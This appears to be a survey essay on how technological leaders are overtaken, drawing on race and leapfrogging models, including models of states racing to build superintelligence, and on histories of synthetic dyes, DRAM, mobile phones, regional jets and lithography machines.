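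Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, considers a leader and a laggard with fixed and equal budgets who must each choose between two research paths, one slightly more promising than the other. If both choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The laggard therefore has a reason to choose a different path, and the leader has a reason to copy the laggard. In equilibrium both choose at random, but the leader takes the better path more often than the laggard does.

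Suppose the better path works 50 percent of the time and the other works 45 percent. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the laggard gains a step in 22.5 percent of rounds (0.45 × 0.5) and loses one in 27.5 percent (0.5 × 0.55), so the gap widens by an average of 0.05 steps per round. The laggard accepts this because following the leader would give it no chance of catching up.

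Cabral acknowledges that the model has limits. If one path is much better than the other, both players take it. The laggard may benefit if it can see the leader's choice before making its own. The number of players also matters. Cabral compares research to sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race can copy the other's course, which sailors call covering. With several boats, it can't cover them all. The model also assumes fixed, equal budgets. A frontrunner with ten times the money could pay for both paths, and would then lose only if the outsider were better at following one of them.

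One of the outsiders is more likely to win if they make different bets. Suppose each of ten outsiders makes a bet with a 5 percent chance of paying off. The chance that at least one succeeds is 5 percent if they all make the same bet, but about 40 percent if they make ten unrelated ones. Each country's own chance is still 5 percent, so no single government has much reason to coordinate different bets. A frontrunner might also quickly copy whichever bet pays off, and bets on new kinds of AI would face the same difficulty.

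Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful or that risk-tolerant people would choose unsafe development more often.

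They then looked for other patterns. Among players who had both just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when they excluded the players' first choices. A lead had no such effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. The opponent's last move had a stronger influence, and an unsafe choice by one player made the other more likely to follow. These results support the theory less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Unsafe development was also faster and better paid, so it was not a pure gamble like the one in Cabral and Anderson's model.

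### A single number for uncertainty

Some models of AI races skip the stages and the choices of path, and use one formula to turn a gap in capability into a chance of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do this for two states that are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. The laggard's chance is

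1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap, σ is the amount of technological uncertainty and e is about 2.718. This is a logistic contest function. With Δ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the exponent is 2.5 and the laggard wins 7.6 percent of the time. If σ is 0.1, its chance is 0.7 percent, and if σ is 0.5, it is 27 percent.

Each state can also pause to make its AI safe. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, which in this example multiplies its odds by about 2.1, so a laggard that races against a pausing leader wins 14.8 percent of the time. But Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that has raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would harm everyone. If the winner takes everything, their equations show that, for these values, the leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has its usual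 reason to gamble, and does better by racing against a paused leader unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.25 times as bad as winning would be good.

Most of the older models leave out this shared danger, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes it central. In its model, the risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced technology, so a follower adds no danger until it takes the lead. If rivals can see at once when the other stops, they both stop in time to limit the risk. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. The model includes no luck in research and no difference in ability between contenders, so it can't show who would win.

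Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications: their race has two players, happens in one shot and ends when somebody wins. With only two players, the formula can't be used to separate the chance that a particular outsider wins from the chance that any outsider wins.

The meaning of σ is a more serious problem. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it only moves the odds towards 50–50. Someone can be very unsure whether superintelligence is possible and still be confident that, if it is, the stronger laboratory would build it first.

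The formula makes more sense as a general version of the lottery. If Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two contenders' efforts and σ is 1, each contender's chance is again its share of the effort. If σ is 0.5, doubling the effort quadruples the chance, and if σ is 2, it takes four times the effort to double the chance. So σ measures how much results depend on things other than effort, and a forecaster could in principle estimate it from past races.

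The record is still too short to choose among the example's three values of σ. From Bostrom's six races, we can't rule out that an outsider's chance of winning is as high as 39 percent. For a gap of 0.5, that allows any σ up to about 1.1, which includes all three values.

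## Why would a leader pass up a better technology?

A follower can overtake a leader by adopting a new technology that the leader turns down, which economists call leapfrogging. The leader may have sound reasons for its choice at the time. In the eighteenth century the Dutch were rich from shipping, banking and trade, and cotton spinning did not attract them. The somewhat poorer English took it up and did far better as a result. Brezis and colleagues built a model in which leapfrogging happens without any business making a mistake.

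### How the model works

The model has two countries, named Britain and the United States, with equal numbers of workers. They produce two goods, food and manufactures. A worker can produce the same amount of food in either country, and this never changes. In manufacturing, workers learn by doing, so the more a country has made in the past, the more each worker can make now. Each addition to experience helps less than the one before.

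Brezis and colleagues assume that experience stays inside the country. They argue that much practical knowledge is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who meet, and they quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that in an industrial district the mysteries of the trade "are as it were in the air". They concede that a city or region might be a better unit of analysis than a country.

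Britain starts with more manufacturing experience, so it makes the manufactured goods and the United States grows the food. Each year of manufacturing adds only to Britain's experience, so the productivity gap widens and Britain keeps its lead.

Wages depend on what people buy. If they spend 60 percent of their income on manufactures, British workers earn 60 percent of world income and American workers earn 40 percent. There are equal numbers of each, so the British wage is 1.5 times the American one (0.6 / 0.4). This ratio holds as long as British workers are more than 1.5 times as productive in manufacturing, because otherwise American factories could undercut them. Further gains in British productivity make manufactures cheaper, which benefits both countries, but don't change the wage ratio.

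Then a new method of manufacturing appears. It is better than the old one for anyone with equal experience of both, but nobody has any experience of it yet. Suppose that British productivity with the old method is 100 and that the new method starts at 75. A British factory that switched would make a quarter less with the same wage bill, so none does. An American factory pays only two-thirds of the British wage, so it can compete if its productivity is more than two-thirds of Britain's. In general, the new method pays for the follower if

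new productivity / old productivity > (1 − μ) / μ

where μ is the share of spending that goes on manufactures. With μ = 0.6 the threshold is 66.7, and 75 is above it. If the American wage is 1, a unit costs 1/75, or 0.0133, to make in the United States with the new method and 1.5/100, or 0.015, in Britain with the old one. The American product is 11 percent cheaper.

A method that started at 60 would cost 0.0167 per unit in the United States, so neither country would adopt it. If it started above 100, the British would want it too. Leapfrogging can therefore happen only if the new method starts between 66.7 and 100. If manufactures took only 55 percent of spending, the wage ratio would be 1.22 and the range would shrink to between 81.8 and 100.

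Once American factories open, their workers learn fast because they are just starting to use a new method, while British workers have little left to learn about the old one. The table shows the change if British productivity stays at 100. Real wages (what a wage can buy) start at 100 in each country.

| American productivity with the new method | British wage as a multiple of the American | Americans in manufacturing | Britons in manufacturing | British real wage | American real wage |
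|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet available | 1.50 | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 7% | 100% | 95 | 107 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 16% | 100% | 89 | 120 |
| 125 | 0.80 | 100% | 10% | 85 | 159 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 85 | 191 |

The two countries change places abruptly when American productivity passes 100. All American workers then move into manufacturing, and most British workers go into farming. Once American productivity passes 150, Britain manufactures nothing. British workers are as productive as ever but 15 percent poorer than at the start, because American competition has driven down the price of what they made. Britain is now the low-wage country, so the next new technology could favour it.

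### What has to be true

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging.

- Wages are much higher in the leading country than in the challenger.
- The new technology seems less productive than the old one to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is not much use in the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old one.

They cite Maddison as evidence that high wages matter. He thought that the Netherlands had an overvalued currency when Britain overtook it, and that Britain had one when the United States overtook it. Like high wages, an overvalued currency makes a country's workers expensive to foreign customers.

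The result also depends on firms being unable to keep what they learn to themselves. If a British manufacturer could do so, and expected the new method to win in the end, it might accept some years of losses in return for a later advantage. In the model, however, its discoveries soon help every other manufacturer in Britain, so it does better to let the others make the early mistakes and switch once the method is cheaper. Since they all reason this way, none of them switches.

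A government could use a subsidy to get firms to adopt the new technology. In the example, covering a quarter of the new method's cost would make it as cheap for British firms as the old one. But the government would have to choose the right technology while it still looked worse than the existing one, and Brezis and colleagues mention the policy only for a "well-informed" government.

The assumption of equal workforces matters for middle-ranked countries. If the United States in the example had half as many workers as Britain, it could not grow all the food the world wanted, and some British workers would have to farm. Farm workers are equally productive everywhere in the model, so wages would be the same in both countries and nobody would adopt a method starting at 75. The wage gap disappears whenever the follower has less than two-thirds of the leader's workforce. A small country can still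 have low wages in reality, because many other producers supply basic goods, but the model does not explain why its wages would be low.

### Protecting existing profits

No firm in this model has profits to lose from the new technology, but other economists start with a monopolist that does. They describe a replacement effect, in which the monopolist may gain less than a newcomer would by inventing a new product, because that product would take sales from the monopolist's old one.

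Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year from its old product and would earn 90 with a new one. If a newcomer invented the new product first, competition would leave the newcomer with 60 and the monopolist with 10. Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist facing no uncertainty would innovate before its rivals, as Brezis and colleagues recount. In the example, the monopolist knows that somebody will get the patent, so it will earn either 90 or 10. The patent is therefore worth 80 a year to it, but only 60 to the newcomer. Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse this. If the discovery may be many years away, the monopolist keeps earning 60 in the meantime, and success would add only 30. The newcomer would gain 60, so it has more reason to hurry.

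These explanations have different consequences for the leading country. A complacent monopolist may lose to a newcomer from the same country, which would preserve the national lead. In the 1993 model, all the leading country's firms reject the new method for the same reason, so only foreign firms can replace them. More competition at home would weaken the replacement effect, but it would not address high wages or knowledge that firms can't keep to themselves.

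### Cycles without an outside shock

Brezis and colleagues assume that a new technology arrives from time to time. Furukawa's *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (2014) shows that the lead can change hands repeatedly without that assumption. In his model, each country builds up knowledge from its own innovations and from foreign ones, which arrive when foreign companies set up production there. It usually learns less efficiently from the foreign ones.

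If innovation is not profitable enough, only the leader innovates. The follower can then never overtake, however well it learns, because it learns only what the leader already knows. If innovation is also profitable in the follower, which has the advantage of lower wages, the follower gains knowledge both from its own innovation and from the leader, and may overtake it. The former leader then learns from the new one, and the lead can alternate forever if the countries learn well enough from each other.

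The profitability requirement is strict. An innovator's profit per unit, discounted for a wait of one period (about twenty years in the model), must at least equal the cost of making the unit. If waiting that long halves the value of a profit, innovators have to charge at least three times what their goods cost to make. Some medicines and software sell at such prices, but most manufactured goods don't. The exact figure depends on Furukawa's simplifications, such as patents that all last one period. His more general point, that a country can't overtake the leader just by learning from it, doesn't depend on that figure.

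### The advantages of backwardness

The idea that an early lead can be a disadvantage is much older than these models. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote of the "penalty of taking the lead". Britain had developed modern industry by trial and error and still had equipment from the earlier stages. Germany could borrow the latest methods without that burden. Veblen's best-known example was Britain's small railway wagons, which he called "silly little bobtailed carriages". British tracks, sidings and loading gear were all built for small wagons, so switching to larger ones meant replacing much of that too. In this account, the follower benefits from having less old equipment to replace, whatever its wages.

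Britain's small coal wagons may be a poor example of a leader passing up a better technology. *Reassessing Technological Backwardness* (2009) defends their use. If small wagons suited the way British merchants bought and delivered coal, railway companies were right to keep them.

Gerschenkron (1962) argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that backward countries often industrialised faster than the pioneers, and by different means, because they were backward. He called Karl Marx's claim that an advanced country shows a less developed one its future a half-truth. The further behind a country was, the more it relied on special institutions to supply capital and direction to new industries. In Germany these were mainly large banks, and in Russia the state. Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, traces the hypothesis to a 25-page essay from 1951.

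Many backward countries stayed backward, so the advantage is at most a potential one. Gerschenkron recognised in later work that countries differed in how much they wanted to industrialise. In some countries furthest behind, the ruling elites had little wish to encourage industrialisation.

Perez and Soete (1988), in *Catching up in technology*, considered when a follower should enter an industry. A newcomer needs capital, scientific knowledge, practical experience and a suitable location, in amounts that change as the technology ages. When a technology is new, nobody has much experience, plants are often small, and universities can supply much of the relevant science. Entry becomes harder as the leaders build up experience. Once the technology is mature, a newcomer can buy much of the know-how in the form of machines, but it needs a lot of capital and the market has little growth left. A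 related paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, includes a warning that mature technologies are not enough for catching up.

The best time to enter is therefore when a new technological paradigm begins. A paradigm is a group of related technologies that changes how many industries work, as microelectronics did. Perez and Soete call such a period a window of opportunity, a term later writers extended to changes in demand and policy. Perez and Soete argue that low wages matter less in this period than the leader's experience losing much of its value. A country still needs enough scientists and engineers to use the opening, and it has to train many of them before anyone knows the opening will come.

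### Synthetic dyes

The synthetic dye industry is a good test of these ideas because its records include the failures that most industrial histories leave out. In *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, Murmann (2003) used a database of dye firms from 1857 to 1914 that he had compiled with the historian Ernst Homburg.

In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old student in London, accidentally made a purple dye while trying to make the malaria drug quinine. He began selling it the following year, and British and French firms led the new industry until about 1865. In 1863 Perkin's professor, August Wilhelm Hofmann, the most distinguished organic chemist in London, predicted that Britain would soon be "the greatest colour producing country in the world". But by 1870 German firms had about half the world market. Germany was not a small country, but it was an outsider judging by the evidence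 at the time.

*The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions* (Murmann, 2002) gives Germany about 85 percent of the market on the eve of the First World War, Switzerland 6.2 percent, Britain 3.1, the United States 1.9 and France 1.2. Other estimates for Germany range from 75 to 90 percent, and the highest includes German-owned plants abroad.

Britain had plenty of raw materials and customers for dyes. It mined about six times as much coal as Germany in 1859, and German dye makers imported much of their coal tar, the main raw material, from British cities. In 1852 Britain had 23 times as many cotton spindles as Germany, so it had a far larger textile industry to buy the dyes.

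German firms were no more likely to survive than British ones. Of the 116 German firms that entered the industry, 91, or 78 percent, had left by 1914. Britain lost 36 out of 47, or 77 percent, and the United States 25 out of 35, or 71 percent. But more firms had entered in Germany, so it ended with 25 to Britain's 11. The number of firms can't fully explain Germany's lead, since its market share was about 27 times Britain's. The German survivors were also much bigger. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst each had about 22 percent of the market.

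#### Universities and patents

Germany had so many dye firms partly because it had so many chemists. Its universities trained more of them than the country could employ, so some started companies and others took jobs in Britain. Germany had about 30 university and technical-college departments of organic chemistry, while France had only two main centres. When the most influential French teacher of industrial organic chemistry died in 1867, the supply of highly qualified French chemists nearly stopped for many years. Hofmann had left Britain for Berlin in 1865, and he went on to advise German firms.

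Public spending on universities probably did more to keep Germany's lead than to win it. At the end of the nineteenth century Prussia, the largest German state, was spending £476,000 on its universities, while the British government spent £26,000. These figures are often cited, but they come too late to explain how Germany took the lead, since it had won half the market some thirty years before. The spending was partly a result of that success, because dye companies lobbied for it and a Bayer director sat in the Prussian parliament.

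Germany also benefited from having no effective patent protection for dyes in the early years. Perkin's British patent shielded his firm from competition. French courts gave one company, La Fuchsine, such a broad patent that at least seven firms moved production to Switzerland, which had no patent law. German firms could copy British and French dyes, and because so many did, they had to find cheaper ways to make them.

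Germany introduced a national patent law in 1877, when its dye industry was already strong. In Zwirn's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), Murmann explains that the dye makers had lobbied for a clause limiting chemical patents to processes. A firm could still sell a competitor's dye if it found another way to make it, so firms had good reason to hire chemists. Several of the larger ones set up research organisations between 1877 and 1883, according to Homburg's *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900* (2009). Murmann doubts that Germany would have had as many strong firms if the law had come in 1858.

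Brenner and Murmann (2017), in *Using Simulation Experiments to Test Historical Explanations*, compared three possible causes of German dominance: the large number of chemists at the start, the late and narrow patent law, and the readiness of German universities to respond to the industry's needs. Only the universities' responsiveness led to German dominance in virtually all the plausible historical settings they simulated. This result depends on how the simulation represents firms and universities, but it is evidence against treating the patent law as the main cause.

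#### Did the four conditions hold?

The fourth condition, that the new technology must eventually be much better, clearly held. World output of synthetic dyes rose from 3,500 tons in 1871 to about 160,000 in 1913, and natural dyes almost disappeared. The price of synthetic alizarin, a substitute for the red dye from the madder plant, fell by 97 percent between about 1870 and 1886.

The third condition largely held too. Experience with plant dyes did little to help a firm synthesise new molecules, though it did help the firm know its customers. Britain's large natural-dye trade also made it harder to build the institutions the new industry needed.

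The evidence on wages is mixed. British firms that wanted the best German chemists had to pay them more than they could earn at home, so German firms had a cost advantage in the skill that mattered most. But this wage gap came from a surplus of chemists in Germany, while the gap in the model covers all workers and comes from the leader's past success.

The second condition did not hold at the start, because Perkin's purple could compete with natural dyes at once, and British firms were the first to make it. The model fits better if the new technology is organised research rather than synthetic dyes. In the 1860s chemists found new colours mainly by trial and error. A theory of molecular structure published in 1865 eventually let them search systematically, but it took more than a decade to have much effect on dye-making. British managers had succeeded without many graduates and were slow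 to hire them. In a 1902 survey of 502 chemists in the British chemical industry, only 59 were graduates of schools of higher education.

The model's assumption about learning fits the dye industry better than its assumption about wages does. Chemists carried knowledge from universities to companies and from one company to another, mostly within Germany and Switzerland. But individual firms still mattered. Jäger and Bayer had both traded in natural dyes before entering the industry in the German town of Barmen, Jäger in 1858 and Bayer in 1863. Bayer became one of the three giants, while Jäger had less than 1 percent of the German market in 1914.

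Switzerland may be a better guide than Germany to what a middle-ranked country can expect. It had no coal, but it had first-rate centres of organic chemistry in Zurich and Geneva, and professors and students moved freely between Swiss and German universities. Its dye industry became the world's second largest, with twice Britain's market share but only about a fourteenth of Germany's.

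## How did latecomers win in chips, phones and aircraft?

A poorer country can often enter an established industry because its wages are low, but low wages alone rarely make it the leader. In *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, Lee and Malerba (2017) tried to explain what else a country needs, using studies of six industries: memory chips, mobile phones, mid-sized jets, cameras, steel and wine.

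### The catch-up cycle

Lee and Malerba divide a country's rise and fall in an industry into four stages. In the first, entry, its firms rely on low costs and often on government help, and many make parts or finished goods for foreign companies. In the second, gradual catch-up, they learn by doing and move to better products, usually by following the leader's path more cheaply. In the third, forging ahead, they overtake the leader. In the fourth, falling behind, another newcomer overtakes them.

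Many countries stop at gradual catch-up. To go further, a country usually needs a window of opportunity. Perez and Soete described technological windows, and Lee and Malerba add two other kinds.

- A demand window may be a new group of customers or a slump. In a slump, established firms cut their spending and suppliers sell equipment cheaply, so a newcomer with money can expand for less.
- A policy window opens when governments change the rules in a newcomer's favour, for example by subsidising local firms or choosing a technical standard.

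The Korean steelmaker POSCO expanded and modernised at low prices during a downturn, and its output passed that of Japan's Nippon Steel in 1998, according to *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry* (Lee and Ki, 2017).

Whether a window of opportunity changes the leader depends on how the newcomer and the leader respond. The newcomer needs enough skill to use the opening, and support from banks, universities and suppliers. The leader may be complacent, or may reasonably judge that the new technology is still worse than the old one. Both outcomes occurred in the camera industry. In the mid-1960s Japanese firms overtook German ones with the single-lens reflex camera, which German companies had invented but were slow to adopt. The later switch to digital versions looked just as radical to customers, but Japan kept its lead because the new cameras used much of the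 existing design and Japanese firms already understood the electronics.

All six industries had changed leader at least once, so they can't show how often a window of opportunity opens and nobody uses it. A later study, Giachetti and Mensah's *Catching-up during technological windows of opportunity* (2023), followed 31 mobile phone makers in India from 2003 to 2020, with separate figures for basic phones and smartphones. A challenger's chance of narrowing the gap with the leader in one category depended on whether that leader also led in the other, how much of the challenger's business was in the first category, and how large that category was.

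### Korea and memory chips

Korea's success in memory chips is probably the clearest upset of the four described here, because Korean experts had doubted it in writing. The main product was DRAM, a chip that holds the data a computer is working on and loses it when the power goes off. A new generation appeared every three or four years, usually with four times the capacity of the last. Customers could replace one maker's chips with another's, so price and reliability decided most sales.

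Japan had already shown how to overtake the leader in this industry. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) recounts how Japanese firms tried to match the latest American chip in the early 1970s, but each time they came close, the Americans brought out the next one. Later in the decade the Japanese firms worked on two generations of chips at once and put most of their effort into manufacturing. In 1980 the American company Hewlett-Packard tested chips from three American and three Japanese makers, and the best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's. Japan took the lead soon afterwards.

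Korea started from a much weaker position. Its early growth had come from garments and shoes, as *Institutions and knowledge* (2018) notes. Foreign companies had been assembling chips there since the mid-1960s, but they imported all the equipment and materials and exported everything they made. In the early 1980s the Korea Development Institute, a public research body, told the government in a confidential report that a chip industry required a population of more than 100 million, an income per head of more than $10,000, and a home market that could absorb over half the output. Korea had about 40 million people and an income of roughly $2,000 per head, and even in 1989 it exported about 90 percent of its chips. One senior official privately predicted that chips would be the first business failure of Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul.

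Samsung produced its first commercial DRAM in 1984, and its memory business then lost money for seven straight years. Samsung could bear this because it was a chaebol, a family-controlled group with companies in many industries, and its other businesses could cover the losses. Korea was an outsider, but Samsung was about as big as the Japanese companies it had to beat, with group sales of $21.1 billion in 1987, against $23.6 billion for Hitachi and $20.2 billion for Toshiba. The 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan also helped, because it kept prices up while Korean firms were recovering their first investments.

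Samsung made two important technical choices in the late 1980s. The first was to use 8-inch wafers, the discs of silicon on which manufacturers print many chips at a time. Most firms used 6-inch wafers, and only IBM had fully switched to 8-inch ones. An 8-inch plant cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but was 1.8 times as productive, so the equipment cost per chip was 22 percent lower. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much, because it ordered during a recession and suppliers offered large discounts to anyone willing to try the new machines. That reduced its equipment cost per chip by a third. The risk was that a new production line might turn out too many faulty chips.

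The other choice was about chip design. The next generation's memory cells would no longer fit on a flat surface, so engineers had to dig trenches into the silicon or stack the cells in layers. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose trenches. Samsung and Hitachi chose stacking because they expected trenched chips to be hard to shrink. Toshiba and NEC ran into production problems and had to switch to stacking halfway through development. Hitachi briefly took the lead, then Samsung passed it to become first in DRAM in 1992 and in all memory chips in 1993. Korea as a country passed Japan only in 1999, slipped back when Hynix, another Korean producer, had financial trouble, and regained first place in 2002.

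Luck played some part in Samsung's success, since the leading firms were evenly divided over stacking. But Hitachi also chose stacking and could not keep its lead, so Samsung's investment is a better explanation. From 1988 to 1991 Samsung spent an average of $396 million a year on DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba and 2.8 times the average of the four main Japanese producers. By these ratios, Samsung accounted for about 41 percent of the five companies' combined spending, and Toshiba for about 18 percent. If chances of winning are proportional to spending, Samsung was the favourite by then. Its rise to that position from nothing in less than ten years is more surprising than its eventual win.

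Japanese firms could have spent more on DRAM, but they expected it to become a commodity with thin profits, so they invested in custom chips instead. The eighteenth-century Dutch had passed up cotton spinning for a similar reason. Korean firms had no better business to move into. They had already invested heavily in memory and could not yet compete in more complex chips.

### Finland and mobile phones

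Finland has about five million people, and in the 1980s Nokia was a conglomerate that made paper, cables, tyres and rubber boots as well as electronics. But it had made mobile phones for the Nordic countries' shared analogue network since the network opened in the early 1980s. The frontrunner was the United States, where Motorola had invented the hand-held mobile phone.

Digital networks gave Nokia an opening. The United States allowed several standards to compete, while European governments and operators agreed on one, GSM, so a phone designed for it could be sold across the continent. One consulting firm, whose view is summarised in RCR Wireless' *Shosteck Report Examines Nokia, Motorola Handset Share*, thought Nokia had realised early that the shared standard would make the European market at least as large as the American one. The firm blamed Motorola's decline on overconfidence. Lee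 and Malerba likewise report that Motorola kept investing heavily in analogue phones because it believed customers would follow its lead. Ordinary people were also beginning to buy mobile phones, which had mostly been business tools.

Nokia and Motorola were close when Nokia took the lead in 1998. The Independent put Motorola's share of the world market in 1997 at 22 percent and Nokia's at 21. In 1998 Nokia sold 37 million phones, 81 percent more than in 1997. Motorola's sales grew by 28 percent, while the market grew by 51 percent. CNNfn's *Nokia overtakes Motorola* (1999) reports estimates that Nokia's share rose from 19.1 to 22.9 percent that year. *Nokia*, a teaching case by Lee and Raza (2000), gives the company 27 percent, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the date is not in dispute.

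Dataquest (1999), the research firm behind the CNNfn estimates, said the change came from the move to digital phones, which made up 84.6 percent of sales in 1998. Motorola still led in analogue phones, but these were less than a sixth of the market.

Nokia led the mobile phone market for 14 years before Samsung overtook it in 2012. In early 2000 Motorola was a distant second with 16 percent of the market, and Samsung was fourth with 6.3 percent, according to RCR Wireless. Touch-screen smartphones later changed what customers wanted. Nokia stayed too long with Symbian, an operating system designed for older phones, while Samsung adopted Google's Android. In *Successive changes in leadership in the worldwide mobile phone industry*, Giachetti and Marchi (2017) attribute the industry's changes of leader to a combination of openings like this one and how aggressively firms competed.

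Lee and Malerba describe the result as a shift in leadership from Finland to South Korea. That is right for the number of phones sold, but the operating systems came from Google and Apple, so the United States regained a lead, this time in software. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014, and Finland lost most of its position in the industry, though Nokia still makes network equipment.

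### Brazil and regional jets

Regional jets are small airliners that connect minor cities with large airports. In the early 1990s the leading makers were British Aerospace and Fokker, a Dutch company. Both made aircraft with roughly 70 to 120 seats. Embraer, which the Brazilian government had founded in 1969, had sold small propeller-driven airliners abroad with some success but had no jet airliner in service.

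The Canadian company Bombardier was the first to overtake the Europeans. It had bought the business-jet maker Canadair and turned one of Canadair's jets into a 50-seat airliner. *Preconditions, windows of opportunity and innovation strategies* (Vertesy, 2017) dates Bombardier's lead to 1995, and the Dutch manufacturer Fokker went bankrupt the following year. The 50-seat size had become attractive for several reasons, including better engines, cheap oil and the deregulation of air travel. The most unusual reason was the "scope clauses" in American pilots' contracts, which stopped regional carriers from flying jets with more than 50 seats on the big airlines' behalf. Pilots' unions at the big airlines had negotiated these clauses to protect their members' jobs from the regional carriers, which paid less.

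Embraer brought out its own 50-seat jet shortly afterwards. It then took the lead by launching, in 1999, a family of completely new aircraft with 70 to 120 seats, the range the Europeans had once dominated. Oil prices rose, and airlines persuaded their pilots to relax the scope clauses, so demand moved towards larger regional jets. Embraer's first new model entered service in 2004, and the company led the market in deliveries the next year.

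The timing was partly luck. A new airliner takes about five years to develop, so Embraer had to commit before it could know what the unions would accept or what fuel would cost. Vertesy (2014), in *Successive leadership changes in the regional jet industry*, concludes that demand has to be favourable both during development and when production starts. A company that launches too early or too late may never recover its costs.

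Bombardier chose to stretch its existing 50-seat jet. According to AirInsight, it did so several times, and the last version, with about 100 seats, was too large for North American airlines. Bombardier also took on a much more ambitious project, the CSeries, which competed with the smallest Airbus and Boeing aircraft. FlightGlobal's opinion piece *Bombardier counts cost of CSeries gamble* argues that this project took most of the aerospace division's research budget and left too little for its other aircraft. Bombardier later left commercial aviation. The CSeries did more damage than stretching the old jet did, so the lesson can't simply be that leaders should take more risks.

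Embraer had help that few private start-ups could expect. The state owned it for its first 25 years, through its long period of learning, and sold it in 1994 after a financial crisis. The government then supported its exports with cheap finance. Embraer bought its engines from General Electric, so Brazil did not have to make everything itself. Vertesy and Szirmai (2010), in *Interrupted innovation*, compared latecomers in aerospace and found that the successful ones had industries that could adapt to radical change. Privatisation probably helped Embraer adapt, although it had built most of its skills under state ownership.

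### The Netherlands and chip-making machines

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines, so more transistors fit on a chip. American firms created the industry, and Nikon and Canon of Japan overtook them during the 1980s. The Netherlands was an outsider, but it had Philips, one of Europe's largest electronics companies, which had been developing its own machine since the 1970s. In 1984 Philips and a smaller Dutch company, ASM International, put this work into a joint venture called ASML. Its first machine sold poorly, and Philips kept the company going through years of losses.

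ASML bought more from other companies than its Japanese competitors did. Nikon and Canon were camera companies and made their own lenses. ASML bought lenses from Carl Zeiss in Germany and concentrated on designing and assembling the whole machine. This made it dependent on its suppliers but let it use the best specialists it could find. Its modular PAS 5500, introduced in 1991, was its first great commercial success, and ASML passed Nikon in the early 2000s.

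By then the industry was looking for a replacement for light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The obvious next step was 157 nanometres, and several companies spent heavily on it. In 2002 Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, argued for keeping the 193-nanometre light and putting water between the lens and the wafer, which has much the same effect as shortening the wavelength. ASML quickly set about building machines that did this. Nikon built them too, but ASML's processed more wafers per hour.

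Extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, took much longer to commercialise. Its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, and air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The machine makes the light by firing a powerful laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Researchers in Japan and the United States showed in the 1980s that EUV could print patterns. ASML joined the effort in the late 1990s and delivered research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only around 2019. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but gave up before they had a commercial machine, which left ASML as the only supplier.

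Foreign partners made ASML's EUV machine possible. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium to pay for EUV research at US government laboratories. American officials did not want Nikon to have access, because Japan was then the main competitor in chips, but they admitted ASML on conditions. Being an outsider helped ASML, since a Dutch company seemed less threatening than a Japanese one. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, ASML's biggest customers, agreed to buy shares in the company and contribute more than a billion euros to its research because they needed the machine. The following year ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company developing the machine's light source.

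The Netherlands is the only country that can build EUV machines, but it needs German mirrors and lasers and an American light source to do so. This dependence gives other governments a say in how the Netherlands uses its lead. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld permission for ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

### When the cycle takes another course

Latecomers do not always replace the leader. Lee and Malerba describe four other outcomes, and *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (Landini, Lee and Malerba, 2017) uses a computer simulation to examine what would produce each. *'History-Friendly' Models of Industry Evolution* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 1999) defines a history-friendly model as a formal model meant to capture the explanations historians and other specialists have given for an industry's development.

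Landini and colleagues based their model on mobile phones and semiconductors. In the standard version, firms from three countries compete, new technologies arrive from outside, and the lead changes hands twice. They then varied the size of the technological change, how attached the leaders were to the old technology, the leaders' initial capabilities, and how much firms gained from further investment.

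| Outcome | What produced it in the model | Example from Lee and Malerba |
|---|---|---|
| Change of leader | A disruptive technology, leaders that stay with the old one, and newcomers that adopt or learn quickly | Mobile phones, 1998 |
| Aborted catch-up | A technological change too small to give newcomers momentum | Irish software |
| Persistent leadership | Leaders that are less attached to the old technology | Korean memory chips since 1993 |
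| Shared leadership | Smaller technological changes and diminishing returns to investment | Wine in the 1990s |
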